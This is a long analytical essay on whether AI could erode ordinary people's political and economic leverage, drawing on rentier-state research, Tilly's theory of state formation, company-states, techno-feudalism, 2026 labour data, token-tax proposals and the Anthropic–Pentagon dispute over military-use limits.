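In the essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine compare a future state funded by AI with a *rentier state*, which lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil rather than taxes on its people. In their view, powerful organisations look after those who bring in money or could remove them from power. An oil state can get by with the roads and skills needed to get its oil to port. They expect AI to weaken the incentive to look after people further than oil does, because oil states still need people in their armies and ministries. Oil also runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries.

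They also suggest that the curse would be taking hold if a government came to rely on corporate taxes as heavily as some states rely on oil or mining. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia, and mining supplies about a third in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. But the share of revenue cannot explain why Norway and Congo differ so much. The two draw similar shares from resources, yet Norway has the second-highest score on the Human Development Index, while nearly three in four people in Congo lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

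When Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905 and had an honest bureaucracy, working courts and a critical press. Its oil fund now holds more than $1.7 trillion, over $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not.

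Autocracies with oil also differ from one another. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single ruler for decades. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who made this comparison, argue that autocrats with oil money build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Most Gulf monarchies fit this pattern, especially Oman.

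Other researchers doubt that resources cause the harm. In 2008 Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte pointed out that a country with few other industries will look dependent on resources regardless of why it is poor. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods, instead of comparing them at one time, and found no sign that growing reliance on resources made them less democratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross re-examined their data in 2014 and concluded that oil did begin to hinder democracy after the 1970s, when governments in developing countries took control of income that had previously gone to foreign companies.

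This last finding suggests that a resource makes rulers independent only if they control the income from it. At present, developers, chip makers and cloud companies receive most of the income from AI. Governments would find this income harder to control than an oil field because companies can move their profits abroad. Most governments may never become AI rentiers. If their citizens lost wages to models hosted in the United States, these governments would lose income tax and gain little in return, so they might need their remaining taxpayers more than before.

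The older democracies share Norway's main advantage, which is that good institutions came before the money. However, oil never made Norwegians unnecessary. They still staffed the hospitals, the army and the tax office, and the state still drew most of its revenue from other sources. Oman's route to a welfare state depends on people being able to threaten a revolt, and Drago and Laine expect surveillance and cheap armed drones to make such threats ineffective. The research on oil therefore supports only the claim that rulers with independent income can neglect people who have no other leverage over them. It cannot show what happens when good institutions remain but people are no longer needed.

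### Jedlička's objection

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the danger worse, so society in their account slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. This is slightly unfair, since they discuss protest and explain why they expect it to fail. But they treat it briefly, as an obstacle for an AI-equipped state to overcome, and hardly consider that protest might change how people use AI in the first place. Jedlička describes several social processes that could have this effect.

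People act on what they believe about a technology, whether or not they are right. A company that blames AI for its layoffs may turn the public against AI even if bad management was the real cause. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) calls AI's overall effect on jobs uncertain, but cites a survey in which 62% of French people thought AI put jobs at risk.

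Shared beliefs can then lead to organised action. Marx's analysis of industrial society gave workers' movements a programme, and his opponents organised against it. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. Jedlička imagines a similar split over AI between "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and investments depend on the industry, and a movement of people it has displaced. Many of the displaced would be skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise than weavers did.

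Early choices can also be hard to reverse. In 1846 the British parliament settled a dispute between railway companies over the width of their tracks, and later lines had to follow its decision. Decisions about whether developers publish their models for anyone to run could have similarly lasting effects. This is a weak reply to Kulveit and colleagues, though, because a choice that is hard to reverse could entrench people's loss of influence as easily as protect against it.

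Countries will adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules. The European Union, with its stronger protection for workers, may absorb job losses better than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party can restrict AI directly if it feels threatened. Jedlička therefore doubts that disempowerment would be global. His opponents answer that competition would put cautious countries at a disadvantage. In support, Drago and Laine cite research on ancient warfare in a later essay of *The Intelligence Curse*. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite could have bronze weapons, and that elite dominated the battlefield. Iron could arm whole infantries, and power and wealth then spread more widely. The case shows that technology can change whom rulers need, but a welfare state today is not in the position of an army without bronze, and the case is poor evidence of how quickly such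 changes happen.

The last of Jedlička's processes is psychological, and it could increase or reduce support for AI systems. In a study he cites, small children bonded within days with robots that could not speak, and went to them for comfort while separated from their mothers. People who grow attached to AI systems may defend them politically. Others may feel that the systems limit their freedom and resist them, which psychologists call reactance. Jedlička does not say which response would be stronger.

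Jedlička combines these ideas in what he calls a *social singularity*. Writers on AI use "technological singularity" for a threshold beyond which AI advances explosively. A social singularity would occur when people expect that threshold and respond strongly enough to redirect the development or use of AI. It could come before the technological singularity and prevent it, so predicting disempowerment might help prevent it by alarming people into action. Jedlička concedes that he cannot say when this would happen, and that events might follow the gradual account for years before unrest broke out. A failed revolt could even strengthen the existing order.

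The best reply is that resistance needs leverage too. By Jedlička's own account, machine-breaking often had only a short-lived effect. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) notes that British real wages stagnated from about 1790 to 1830, although output per worker grew quickly, because workers lacked the bargaining power to claim a share. Factories eventually gave them new work, and that work gave them new leverage over employers. If AI also did the new work, anger alone would not restore that leverage.

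This reply is strong if people resist late but much weaker if they resist early, because employers and governments still need people today. The dispute is therefore mostly about when people would resist. Jedlička needs them to act before they lose their leverage, when most of them have not yet felt the loss.

### Has labour already lost its bargaining position?

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. It sorted occupations into five groups by how far language models could do their tasks. Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment rose by about 6% across the sample and by about 4% in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI, so AI had not caused mass unemployment.

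Workers aged 22 to 25 fared worse. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and rose by about 10% in the other three. Relative to where each started, employment in the exposed jobs ended 19% lower than in the rest, compared with a gap of 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and they did not adjust base pay in the same way. The declines were concentrated in jobs where AI mainly does the task for the worker, while employment was flat or rising in jobs where it mainly assists.

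These figures do not prove that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for education, and some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT. National surveys also show a smaller gap than ADP's records, which over-represent large firms. Iscenko and Curto Millet called the AI explanation flawed in a January 2026 paper for the US think tank EIG, when the estimated gap was 16%. The gap has since kept widening, long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when technology firms are excluded, so a temporary downturn in technology hiring is a less convincing explanation.

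European evidence is similar but more limited. According to Gizmodo, an Irish government report found that employers had adjusted mainly through hiring and had displaced few existing staff. The Banque de France surveyed some 7,000 firms between February and April 2026, and Genre and Parpais report that these firms expect AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years. In *AI and the US labour market*, the European Central Bank economists Moder and Pommer (2026) find small effects on total US employment but growing evidence of harm to particular groups.

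Slower hiring has mixed effects on workers' leverage. Experienced staff, whom employers would miss most in a strike, have kept their jobs. But when a company only stops recruiting, there are no dismissed colleagues who know each other and share a grievance, so the organised resistance Jedlička expects may be slow to form. Unions also shrink if few young workers replace those who retire.

Labour's share of income has clearly fallen. Workers received about 65% of output just after the Second World War, according to Mother Jones' *It's a bad time to be an American worker* (2026). By the second quarter of 2026 they received 52.8%, the lowest figure since records began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026). In the third quarter the share was 1.6% lower than a year earlier, or a little under one percentage point, according to the Bureau's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) series.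 That is faster than the average postwar fall of about 0.15 points a year, though single years vary a lot.

By a different measure, from the Commerce Department, pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter. In Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026), the economist Elise Gould blames this on workers' lack of "leverage to bid up their wages".

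AI cannot explain most of the decline in American workers' share of income. McGeever, in *Can productivity boom lift US workers' record low share of GDP?*, cites estimates that productivity rose by more than 90% between 1980 and 2025 while hourly pay rose by 33%, and names weaker bargaining power, globalisation and earlier technology as causes. The long decline also conflicts with Kulveit and colleagues' description of labour's share as remarkably stable. American workers lost a good part of their share before modern AI, yet the country kept its elections and public schools. Either workers' share of income is a poor measure of their political leverage, or institutions respond very slowly when that leverage falls.

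### What would confirm the argument

Evidence that AI is weakening people's leverage would be stronger if the hiring gap for young workers spread to experienced workers and to pay, in jobs where employers use AI to replace people. A falling labour share would not be enough, because weak unions could also cause one. Kulveit and colleagues would also track AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make.

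Even these changes would confirm only the economic half of the argument. The political half predicts that once governments draw much less of their revenue from people's work, they will neglect most voters without facing consequences. A clear case would be a democracy that kept holding fair elections but cut schools and health care against the wishes of a lasting majority, and could safely ignore strikes. If wages became a minor source of revenue and voters still won better public services for a decade or more, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

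### Remedies

Governments could require humans to make important decisions and restrict what AI systems may own. Kulveit and colleagues think such rules would mostly delay people's loss of leverage. The more a rule costs a company, the more the company gains by evading it, and countries without the rule may grow faster.

Drago and Laine would rather build technology that keeps people economically useful. The payroll data give this approach some support, since employment held up where AI assisted workers. But a tool that assists workers can come to replace them as it improves. Each time the nurses in the hypothetical hospital corrected the tool, they helped train it to replace them.

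Paying everybody a basic income would protect living standards while the payments lasted. Carvalho doubts they would last, because elites who no longer needed the population would have no reason to support them. Giving people shares in AI companies might provide a firmer claim, though ownership doesn't guarantee power. England's landed aristocracy was rich when the industrial revolution began but still lost influence to industrialists.

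Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on AI use. Developers usually charge by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes, and the customer's country would add a percentage to the bill. Countries without a frontier developer would therefore benefit, and moving a data centre abroad would not avoid the tax. Irwin and colleagues prefer this to taxing computation, because if a model became able to do the same job with half the computation, a computation tax would raise half as much even though the model replaced just as much work.

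Cloud companies would count the tokens. Where they could not verify a count, they would charge a standard amount for that type of model, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the model's inner workings. Irwin and colleagues admit that only these inspections would work at present, and that developers would resist them to protect their secrets. Companies could avoid the tax by running free models on their own machines. The United States might retaliate, as it threatened to with tariffs over European taxes on digital services, but a large group of countries acting together would be harder to intimidate.

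A more basic weakness is that the tax would apply only to final consumption, to avoid discouraging investment. Someone chatting with a model at home would pay it, but a bank that replaced its clerks with the same model would not. The tax might raise money, but it would do little to make employers prefer people. It would also make the government depend partly on income from AI, which is the concern behind the rentier comparison.

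Irwin and colleagues want legislators to pass the tax before governments lose their reasons to care about citizens, but would consider collecting it only after AI has transformed growth or profits. Legislators could pass a law now that takes effect later, but a government that no longer needed its citizens by then would be free to repeal it.

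## Where comparisons with the formation of states fail

Governments have needed their citizens for so long partly because of how states formed. European rulers needed money and soldiers for their wars, and the people who provided these could ask for something in return. Some writers compare today's technology companies with those rulers, which is partly reassuring because the rulers eventually had to concede rights. But scholars still dispute this account of European history, and most of it does not fit a company that sells access to AI models.

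### How war made states

Charles Tilly argued in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985) that war made European states without anyone intending it. He compared rulers to racketeers, who create a danger and then charge for protection from it. Governments often provoked or invented the threats they protected people from, and their own soldiers and tax collectors could be the greatest danger their subjects faced. Tilly thought governments offered more than this, but he rejected the idea that people had founded states by agreement.

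A lord who wanted to defeat his neighbours needed men, food and weapons, which he took from the population he controlled. To take them regularly, he needed tax offices, accounts, courts and police. These also helped him subdue local rivals, whose castles and private armies might otherwise serve his enemies. The Tudors broke up the armed retinues of England's great lords, and from the 1620s Louis XIII of France and his minister Richelieu demolished the castles of rebel nobles. With fewer rivals at home, a ruler could take more from the population and fight bigger wars.

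Rulers borrowed when taxes could not cover the cost of their wars. In 1522 Francis I of France borrowed 200,000 francs from the merchants of Paris to fight the emperor Charles V. By 1715 war had raised the royal debt to about 3 billion francs, roughly eighteen years of revenue. Wars also raised taxes, which rarely fell back to their old level. British taxes rose from 15% to 24% of national income during the Napoleonic Wars.

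Rulers needed more administration when money was harder to collect. Prussia had few people and little trade, so it needed an enormous bureaucracy to fund an army that matched its neighbours'. England had a richer, more commercial economy and could tax goods passing through its ports, so it needed a smaller bureaucracy.

Where ordinary people resisted strongly, rulers made concessions, such as guarantees of rights, representative assemblies and courts of appeal. Resistance worked best when the people had powerful allies. Several rebellions against the Tudors changed England's political institutions far less than the revolution of 1640, when much of the gentry turned against Charles I. Concessions restricted later rulers, because assemblies could refuse taxes and bankers could refuse credit.

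Tilly admitted that the essay contained "no evidence worthy of the name". He supplied much more evidence in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), which describes three paths to the modern state. In Russia and Brandenburg, which had few rich towns, rulers relied on coercion. They took soldiers and grain by force, and gave landlords power over the peasants in return for help. In Genoa and the Dutch Republic, rulers relied on capital. They hired ships and soldiers with merchants' money, and the merchants kept control of fairly small governments. France and England combined the two, with large rural populations to recruit from and rich towns to borrow from. Their rulers had to deal with both landlords and capitalists, and they built national armies under their own command. Tilly argues that states that took the combined path eventually proved best at war, so other states had to copy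 them or lose.

### Why people could not leave

Tilly's account depends on people staying where a tax collector can find them. In the first volume of *The Sources of Social Power*, Michael Mann uses the idea of *social caging* to explain why they stayed. For most of prehistory, people who disliked a leader could move away, so authority rarely lasted. But farmers along rivers such as the Tigris and Euphrates put years of work into irrigated fields they could not take with them, and the land beyond was much poorer. When leaders began to make demands, most farmers would have lost more by leaving than by paying.

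James Scott's *Against the Grain*, a history of the earliest states that Wang reviews, adds two reasons. Between 3500 and 2500 BCE the Euphrates shrank, and people crowded along the remaining channels. They also grew grain, which officials can measure, store and tax. Cassava can stay in the ground for up to two years, so a collector would have to dig up every root. The first states in the region appeared more than four thousand years after people there had begun to farm and settle, so farming alone was not enough to produce a state.

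Subjects could still threaten to leave long afterwards. The political scientist Hendrik Spruyt notes in *War, Trade, and State Formation* (2007) that European rulers knew their subjects might turn to a rival, and this limited what the rulers could demand.

### Objections to Tilly

In late medieval Europe, territorial states had serious competitors, including city-states such as Venice and the Hansa, a league of trading towns in northern Europe. In *The Sovereign State and Its Competitors*, Spruyt rejects the common view that states replaced these rivals because they were larger and better at war. *Institutional Selection in International Relations* (Spruyt, 1994) reports that Venice and its mainland territories had 60% more revenue than France around 1450. By some estimates, Genoa could raise 40,000 soldiers in 1295, while France's standing army had about 14,000 in the mid-fifteenth century.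 No particular defeat ended the Hansa, and tiny principalities survived in Germany until well into the nineteenth century.

Spruyt's explanation is that kings could bind their subjects. They gradually standardised coins, weights and laws within a fixed border, which made trade cheaper. Other rulers could also trust a king's treaties, because he could stop his subjects from breaking them. The Hansa had no fixed territory, and it was often unclear whether its negotiators spoke for every town. Some towns eventually left it for the protection of territorial princes.

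Spruyt also questions Tilly's timing and his three paths. Norman and French kings had effective administrations by the thirteenth century, before the changes in warfare that supposedly made them necessary. And a place with little capital did not have to be ruled by coercion, since a king who needed labour could in principle have sided with the peasants against their landlords.

Tilly's defenders can answer that he and Spruyt are mostly explaining different things. Spruyt asks why one form of rule displaced others, while Tilly is more concerned with why governments grew so large. Spruyt agrees that war had a profound effect on the growth of governments, and regards that question as largely settled.

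The sociologist Miguel Angel Centeno raised a different problem in *Blood and Debt* (2002), which is that Latin American states fought wars in the nineteenth century but mostly remained weak. Their wars were usually limited, and governments paid for them with foreign loans, printed money and customs duties instead of taxing the rich. Ruling groups were also divided, and states had little administration for a war to strengthen.

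In a 2021 article, the political scientist Luis Schenoni replied that the effect of war on a state depended on whether it won or lost. Winners went on building their states while losers fell behind, so an average across the region hides the effect. Wang reports a separate defence, that Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa indirectly support Tilly because they had no large-scale wars and did not develop strong states. The two defences are hard to reconcile, because if Latin America had too little war to test the theory, its wars can hardly confirm it.

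Didac Queralt's *Pawned States* (2022) describes how rulers around the world in the nineteenth century could borrow cheaply in London and other financial centres, and so fight wars without taxing their own people. If they later defaulted, creditors might take over part of their revenue. The Ottoman Empire stopped paying in the 1870s, and from 1881 an administration run for its foreign bondholders collected several of its taxes.

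This objection partly supports Tilly's argument, because Queralt finds that war did strengthen taxation when rulers could not easily borrow abroad. But foreign money was not always bad for liberty. Spruyt cites Brian Downing's finding that some states escaped absolutism because colonies or allies paid for their defence, so rulers did not have to take as much from people at home.

Anna Grzymala-Busse argues in *Sacred Foundations* (2023) that the medieval Church shaped European states before the wars Tilly emphasises. Popes kept the Holy Roman Empire divided by supporting the emperor's opponents. Kings also copied the Church's courts, record-keeping and taxation, and its practice of summoning representatives to give consent. Defenders of Tilly can reply that even if rulers copied the form of these institutions, war explains why they needed so many of them. Church and war were also hard to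 separate, as with England's Saladin tithe of 1188, an early tax on income and movable goods that paid for a crusade.

War therefore looks like one cause of state formation among several, and it strengthened states mainly when rulers had to get money and men from their own population. To apply Tilly's argument to AI, we have to ask where developers get what they need.

### Testing each link against AI developers

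Tilly warned that Europe's past was not a simple guide to the future of poor countries. His warning applies even more to AI companies, because nobody in his account resembles them except perhaps the bankers.

| Link in the European account | Frontier developers | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Rulers took money and men from their subjects | They sell to customers and raise money from investors | Mostly not |
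| Rulers had armies | They have no armed force | No |
| Subjects could not easily leave | Most users can switch, but some only at great cost | Partly |
| No higher authority governed rival rulers | They grow inside states that already exist | No |
| Institutions developed over centuries | Their income and products change within months or years | No |
| Rulers needed the people they bargained with | Their product may replace those people | For now |

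French peasants had to pay for the king's wars, whereas Anthropic's customers pay because they expect a model to be useful and can cancel if it disappoints them. Cancelling is much safer than a tax revolt, but customers who can cancel have less reason to organise, and in Tilly's account rulers conceded assemblies to people who had organised.

In *Oligarchic sovereignty* (Atal, Taggart and colleagues, 2025), a collection of short essays on technology owners and the state, Sarah Logan suggests a different kind of extraction. Technology companies collect data from as much of human life as they can, and she regards this as the source of their owners' wealth. This is closer to a tax, since people do not exactly choose to give up their data. But they do not immediately miss it, so few resist, and without resistance nobody has to offer them concessions.

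Investors resemble the bankers who lent to kings, though they have won much less influence. In Tilly's capital-rich states, the people with money often ran the government, whereas Anthropic's outside shareholders have few votes. One reason may be that shareholders can sell their shares, as Anthropic's probably would if they were unhappy. The French crown's failure to repay its Parisian lenders, by contrast, helped turn them against it in the Fronde, the civil wars of 1648 to 1653.

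The second link, armed force, is missing. Developers can suspend an account, but they need a court and the police to collect a debt or remove an intruder. Alina Utrata, another contributor to the collection by Atal and colleagues, argues that control over computer systems can substitute for persuasion, because a company can switch off something that a government depends on. This is a real form of power, but unlike an army's, it works only on those who depend on the system, and only until they find another.

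AI developers partly meet Tilly's definition of a racket because they add to a danger and charge for protection against it. They build models that can find security flaws and write attack code, and they also sell models that help customers find those flaws first. However, a racketeer threatens people who refuse to pay, and developers do not attack companies that decline to subscribe. Tilly considers someone a legitimate protector if they sell a needed defence against a danger they have little control over. Developers seem to fall somewhere between racketeers and legitimate protectors, since each adds to the danger but none could end it by stopping alone.

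Users can also leave a developer much more easily than a Mesopotamian farmer could leave his fields, as the Department of War showed when it changed suppliers. A developer that treated its customers as harshly as kings treated peasants would soon lose most of them.

This link holds in part, because switching can be expensive. Farmers stayed because of what they would have had to abandon. A ministry may be in a similar position if it has rebuilt its procedures around one model and stored its records with that model's supplier. Cloud computing shows how far such dependence can go. Logan reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft together have 63% of the world cloud market and that Indonesia has moved its whole immigration service to Amazon's cloud. European governments have tried and so far failed to build alternatives, and many European firms prefer the American services.

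In these cases, though, customers find it hard to leave a cloud company, which may not be the developer of the model. A customer that uses Claude through Amazon's cloud can often try a rival's model there without moving its data. Google is an exception because it has both a cloud business and frontier models.

Competition among AI developers is perhaps the closest parallel to Tilly's Europe, because it forces each developer to raise more money and buy more computing power, much as war forced kings to raise more taxes. But a defeated prince lost his land to the victor, whereas a failed developer goes to bankruptcy court, and regulators can block a rival from buying its remaining assets. Kings also had to disarm the great lords before they could claim a monopoly of force, while developers operate in countries where this was done centuries ago.

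AI developers also rely on existing states to back their decisions. Tilly borrows a definition of legitimacy from the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe, who thought it depended less on the consent of the governed than on whether other authorities would back a decision. By that standard, a developer's terms of service have authority only as far as courts will uphold them. Kings also wanted recognition from other rulers, but a king could hold his territory for years without it.

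The fifth link is time, and AI is changing much faster than states formed. Richelieu declared a royal monopoly of force in the 1620s, but the crown took another half-century to achieve it. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold in the year to September 2026. Europeans won their rights over generations of revolts and settlements, and each settlement could serve as a precedent for the next. AI users may face new terms with every update, before they have worked out what to demand about the old ones.

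Companies also tend to lose their position sooner than states do. Daniel Drezner, in the collection by Atal and colleagues, reports that none of the ten biggest companies by market value in 1980 was still in the top ten in 2025, and only one from 2000 was. Among the biggest countries by GDP, 80% of those from 1980 and all of those from 2000 were still on the list. A developer could therefore change how a country works and lose its lead before anyone had won a lasting concession from it. Governments can also act much faster than Richelieu could, because they already have the laws and officials they need. The export control of June 2026, for example, took effect almost at once.

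The most important link in Tilly's account is the last, in which rulers conceded rights because they needed soldiers, taxpayers and lenders. AI may reduce the need for soldiers and taxpayers, but this would do more to free governments and employers from having to bargain than to free developers. Comparing the developer to a king therefore overlooks the developer's customers, who are the most likely to gain power over others.

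The end of Tilly's essay, about the twentieth century, seems more relevant here than his account of Europe. Many new states got their weapons and military training from outside powers such as the United States and the Soviet Union. Their armies had not needed to bargain with the population for the means to fight, so they faced few of the restraints that European armies had come to accept. The new states' armies could overshadow every other organisation in the country and had strong incentives to seize power.

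A government that rented its analysts, clerks and eventually its soldiers from an AI supplier could become like one of these client states. It would still have to bargain, but with the supplier, which wants payment and has little reason to insist on elections or independent courts. The similarity is limited for now because AI cannot yet do most of what soldiers and officials do, and governments with frontier models still rely on taxpayers.

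### Company-states

In *Outsourcing Empire* (2020), the international relations scholars Andrew Phillips and J. C. Sharman offer a better precedent for powerful companies. They study *company-states*, chartered trading companies that also governed territory and waged war. The most famous were the Dutch and English East India Companies. Seventeenth-century European rulers wanted trade and influence in Asia but had little means of acting so far away. Charters let them use private investors' money instead of their own. Because letters took many months to arrive, the rulers also authorized the companies to make treaties and fight wars without waiting for instructions.

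Unlike Tilly's account, this explains why a state would willingly give a company some of its own powers. Modern governments do this on a smaller scale when they cannot easily build something themselves. According to Atal and colleagues, Amazon claimed in 2020 that its cloud served more than 6,000 government agencies, including the CIA.

Maha Rafi Atal, who introduces the collection, also sees a similarity in ambition. In 2021 the governor of Nevada proposed letting technology companies set up local governments with their own taxes, courts and school districts if they bought at least 78 square miles of land and invested $1 billion. He soon backed down after a public outcry. Elon Musk has planned a company town, Starbase, around SpaceX's site in Texas, and some investors have backed attempts to found private cities elsewhere.

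Atal acknowledges that the comparison breaks down because colonial companies had armies, while technology owners need the state to turn their property into territory. For example, after one group of investors failed to buy and govern Greenland, some technology owners encouraged the American government to acquire it. Jack Taggart and Seth Schindler argue in the same collection that states are increasingly drawing technology companies into their rivalries with each other, so the companies may be more like instruments of the state than rival sovereigns. The territorial schemes are also poor evidence about frontier AI developers, since most of the schemes come from cryptocurrency, space and investment firms.

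A charter usually gave a company a monopoly on its country's trade with a region. Frontier AI developers have no such protection from domestic rivals, so each of them is easier for a government to replace.

The decline of the company-states may be more instructive than their rise. In Phillips and Sharman's account, they lost their purpose as governments became able to rule distant territories themselves and as Europeans came to see business and government as separate activities. The English company gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes in 1765, but by 1772 it was so short of money that it asked the government for a loan. Parliament used the opportunity to tighten its supervision of the company in 1773. It then removed the company's trading privileges in stages, and in 1858, after a great rebellion, the Crown took over the government of India. If a developer with hundreds of billions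 of dollars in commitments ever needed a rescue, its government would have a similar opportunity, although Britain took 85 years to move from tighter supervision to direct rule.

Company rule also gave the governed little voice. Utrata cites the political theorist David Ciepley, who notes that medieval kings often chartered towns and guilds whose members elected their own leaders. Modern democracies, by contrast, charter companies in which only shareholders vote. The towns were often the bodies that bargained with kings, and users of AI models have no comparable body.

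### Feudalism

Other writers look further back, to the centuries when lords held much of the power that later belonged to states. *AI and Leviathan* (2023), an essay by the economist Samuel Hammond for the Foundation for American Innovation, describes a "techno-feudalist" future he expects if the US government barely adapts to AI. Officials would respond too slowly, so private companies would take over more public services, including protection against the misuse of AI.

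Hammond gives airports as an example of how this already works. Passengers accept searches and face scanners there that they would resent from the police in the street. He argues that people often trust private organisations with such powers because these organisations are restrained by competition and contracts, and can exclude anyone who breaks the rules. The change can also be quick. In New York, taxis' share of trips fell from about 90% to about 10% in five years as people moved to services like Uber, which monitor drivers through ratings instead of city licences. In his scenario, neighbourhoods later buy their own surveillance drones, cities reorganise as company towns, and by the late 2030s the federal government does little except manage contracts.

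The scenario shows how a state could lose functions without a war or a vote, because people prefer a private service. "Feudalism" is an odd name for this, since a serf could not leave his lord's land without permission, whereas Hammond says people who dislike a private organisation's rules can always move, quit or leave. The name fits the end of his story better, when rural areas are so dangerous that few people go outside the secured cities. People would then be legally free to leave but would have nowhere safe to go, which is close to Mann's cage.

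His forecast also depends on the government staying passive. That may prove right for services he discusses, such as schools and weather forecasting. It has been less accurate for frontier models, because the US government has used export controls and its purchasing power against their developers.

Littlejohn, in *The Rise of Techno-feudalism*, draws on the Wars of the Roses, the civil wars of fifteenth-century England. He defines feudalism as a system in which large property-holders, rather than representatives of the whole public, exercise political power. If AI companies are weakening states, his case is a more relevant comparison than Tilly's, because England already had an effective central government, which then lost power to its subjects.

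Henry VI managed his finances badly and could not reliably pay soldiers and officials. He left more of the government's work to great nobles, who used their wealth to feed and employ large followings. The most powerful was Richard Neville, Earl of Warwick. He was the richest man in England after the king and commanded its largest standing army, at Calais. Warwick helped put Edward IV on the throne in 1461, quarrelled with him, briefly restored Henry, and died in battle in 1471.

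Littlejohn sees the same pattern in an indebted American government that cannot match private salaries and hands more and more work to technology companies. These companies then use their wealth to influence elections and laws. After the Department of War's clash with Anthropic over military use, he concluded that the government needed Anthropic more than Anthropic needed it.

Warwick could make kings because he had soldiers. Anthropic has no soldiers, so it could only argue against the export control of June 2026 while obeying it. Warwick's household also depended on him for its living and might fight for him, while a developer's customers are more likely to complain about the interruption and try another model. Littlejohn's explanation of why governments outsource seems sound, but it does not show that their suppliers can overthrow them.

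His preferred remedy comes from a later period, the early twentieth century, when Theodore Roosevelt brought large companies under firmer federal control and the law treated railways as *common carriers*, which had to serve all customers fairly. A similar rule could stop a dominant AI developer from favouring its friends. Applied strictly, it would also prevent a developer from reserving a dangerous model for organisations it has checked, so the law would need an exception for safety. Someone would then have to decide which models were dangerous, and developers would know more about that than anyone else.

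### Who can demand terms

These comparisons support a narrower claim than any of their proponents make. People who supply something scarce can demand terms for it if the buyer cannot easily take it by force or get it elsewhere. This was true of the merchants who financed Dutch wars, and it does not depend on armies, territory or centuries of development.

Scarcity alone does not give suppliers lasting bargaining power. Spruyt explains that after plague killed much of Europe's population in the fourteenth century, labour was scarce and peasants could bargain harder with landowners. In Prussia, however, the ruler and the landlords later joined forces and bound peasants to the land, so peasants could no longer withhold their work, even though it was still valuable. Suppliers therefore need a way to refuse together or to leave, and an agreement that will outlast the shortage. Assemblies and courts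 mattered in Europe because they could preserve a concession after the king had got his money.

Senior researchers, chip makers and cloud companies can already demand terms from AI developers in this way. Workers whose employers still need them can also do so, though less directly. A town with spare electricity can set conditions for a data centre, although the developer may build in another town instead. An ordinary subscriber has very little leverage.

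Terms also don't necessarily benefit anyone except the people who negotiate them. Spruyt recounts that Venice's leading families governed themselves, but the mainland towns under their rule called Venice "the city of three thousand tyrants". An AI researcher with a rare skill can use it to insist on safety tests, which might protect millions of people, or to ask for more shares for themselves.

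## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over military use

In February 2026 the US Department of War told Anthropic to drop its last two limits on how the military could use its models, and Anthropic refused. The dispute is the clearest test so far of whether a government can dictate the terms on which a developer supplies it. The department barred Anthropic from its systems and from its contractors' military work, and an appeals court let it do so. By late November, Anthropic had still not accepted the department's terms.

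### From agreement to ultimatum

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and until the dispute the Pentagon had not treated Anthropic's usage limits as a security risk. The parties agree on most of the facts, which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The version of Claude for national security users had looser rules than the commercial one. For example, it allowed offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

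Only the contract enforced these two limits. Once a model runs on the department's systems, Anthropic cannot change it, switch it off or see what users ask it.

In autumn 2025 the department planned to put Claude on its GenAI.mil platform and told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two exceptions. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. After that, accepting Anthropic's exceptions would have meant departing from a general policy.

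Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft clauses by email from December to March. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not anticipated when they wrote existing law. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. Both sides also argued publicly, Amodei in a long essay and a newspaper interview.

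On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called the company's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the second treated Claude as essential even though the first treated it as too dangerous to use. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

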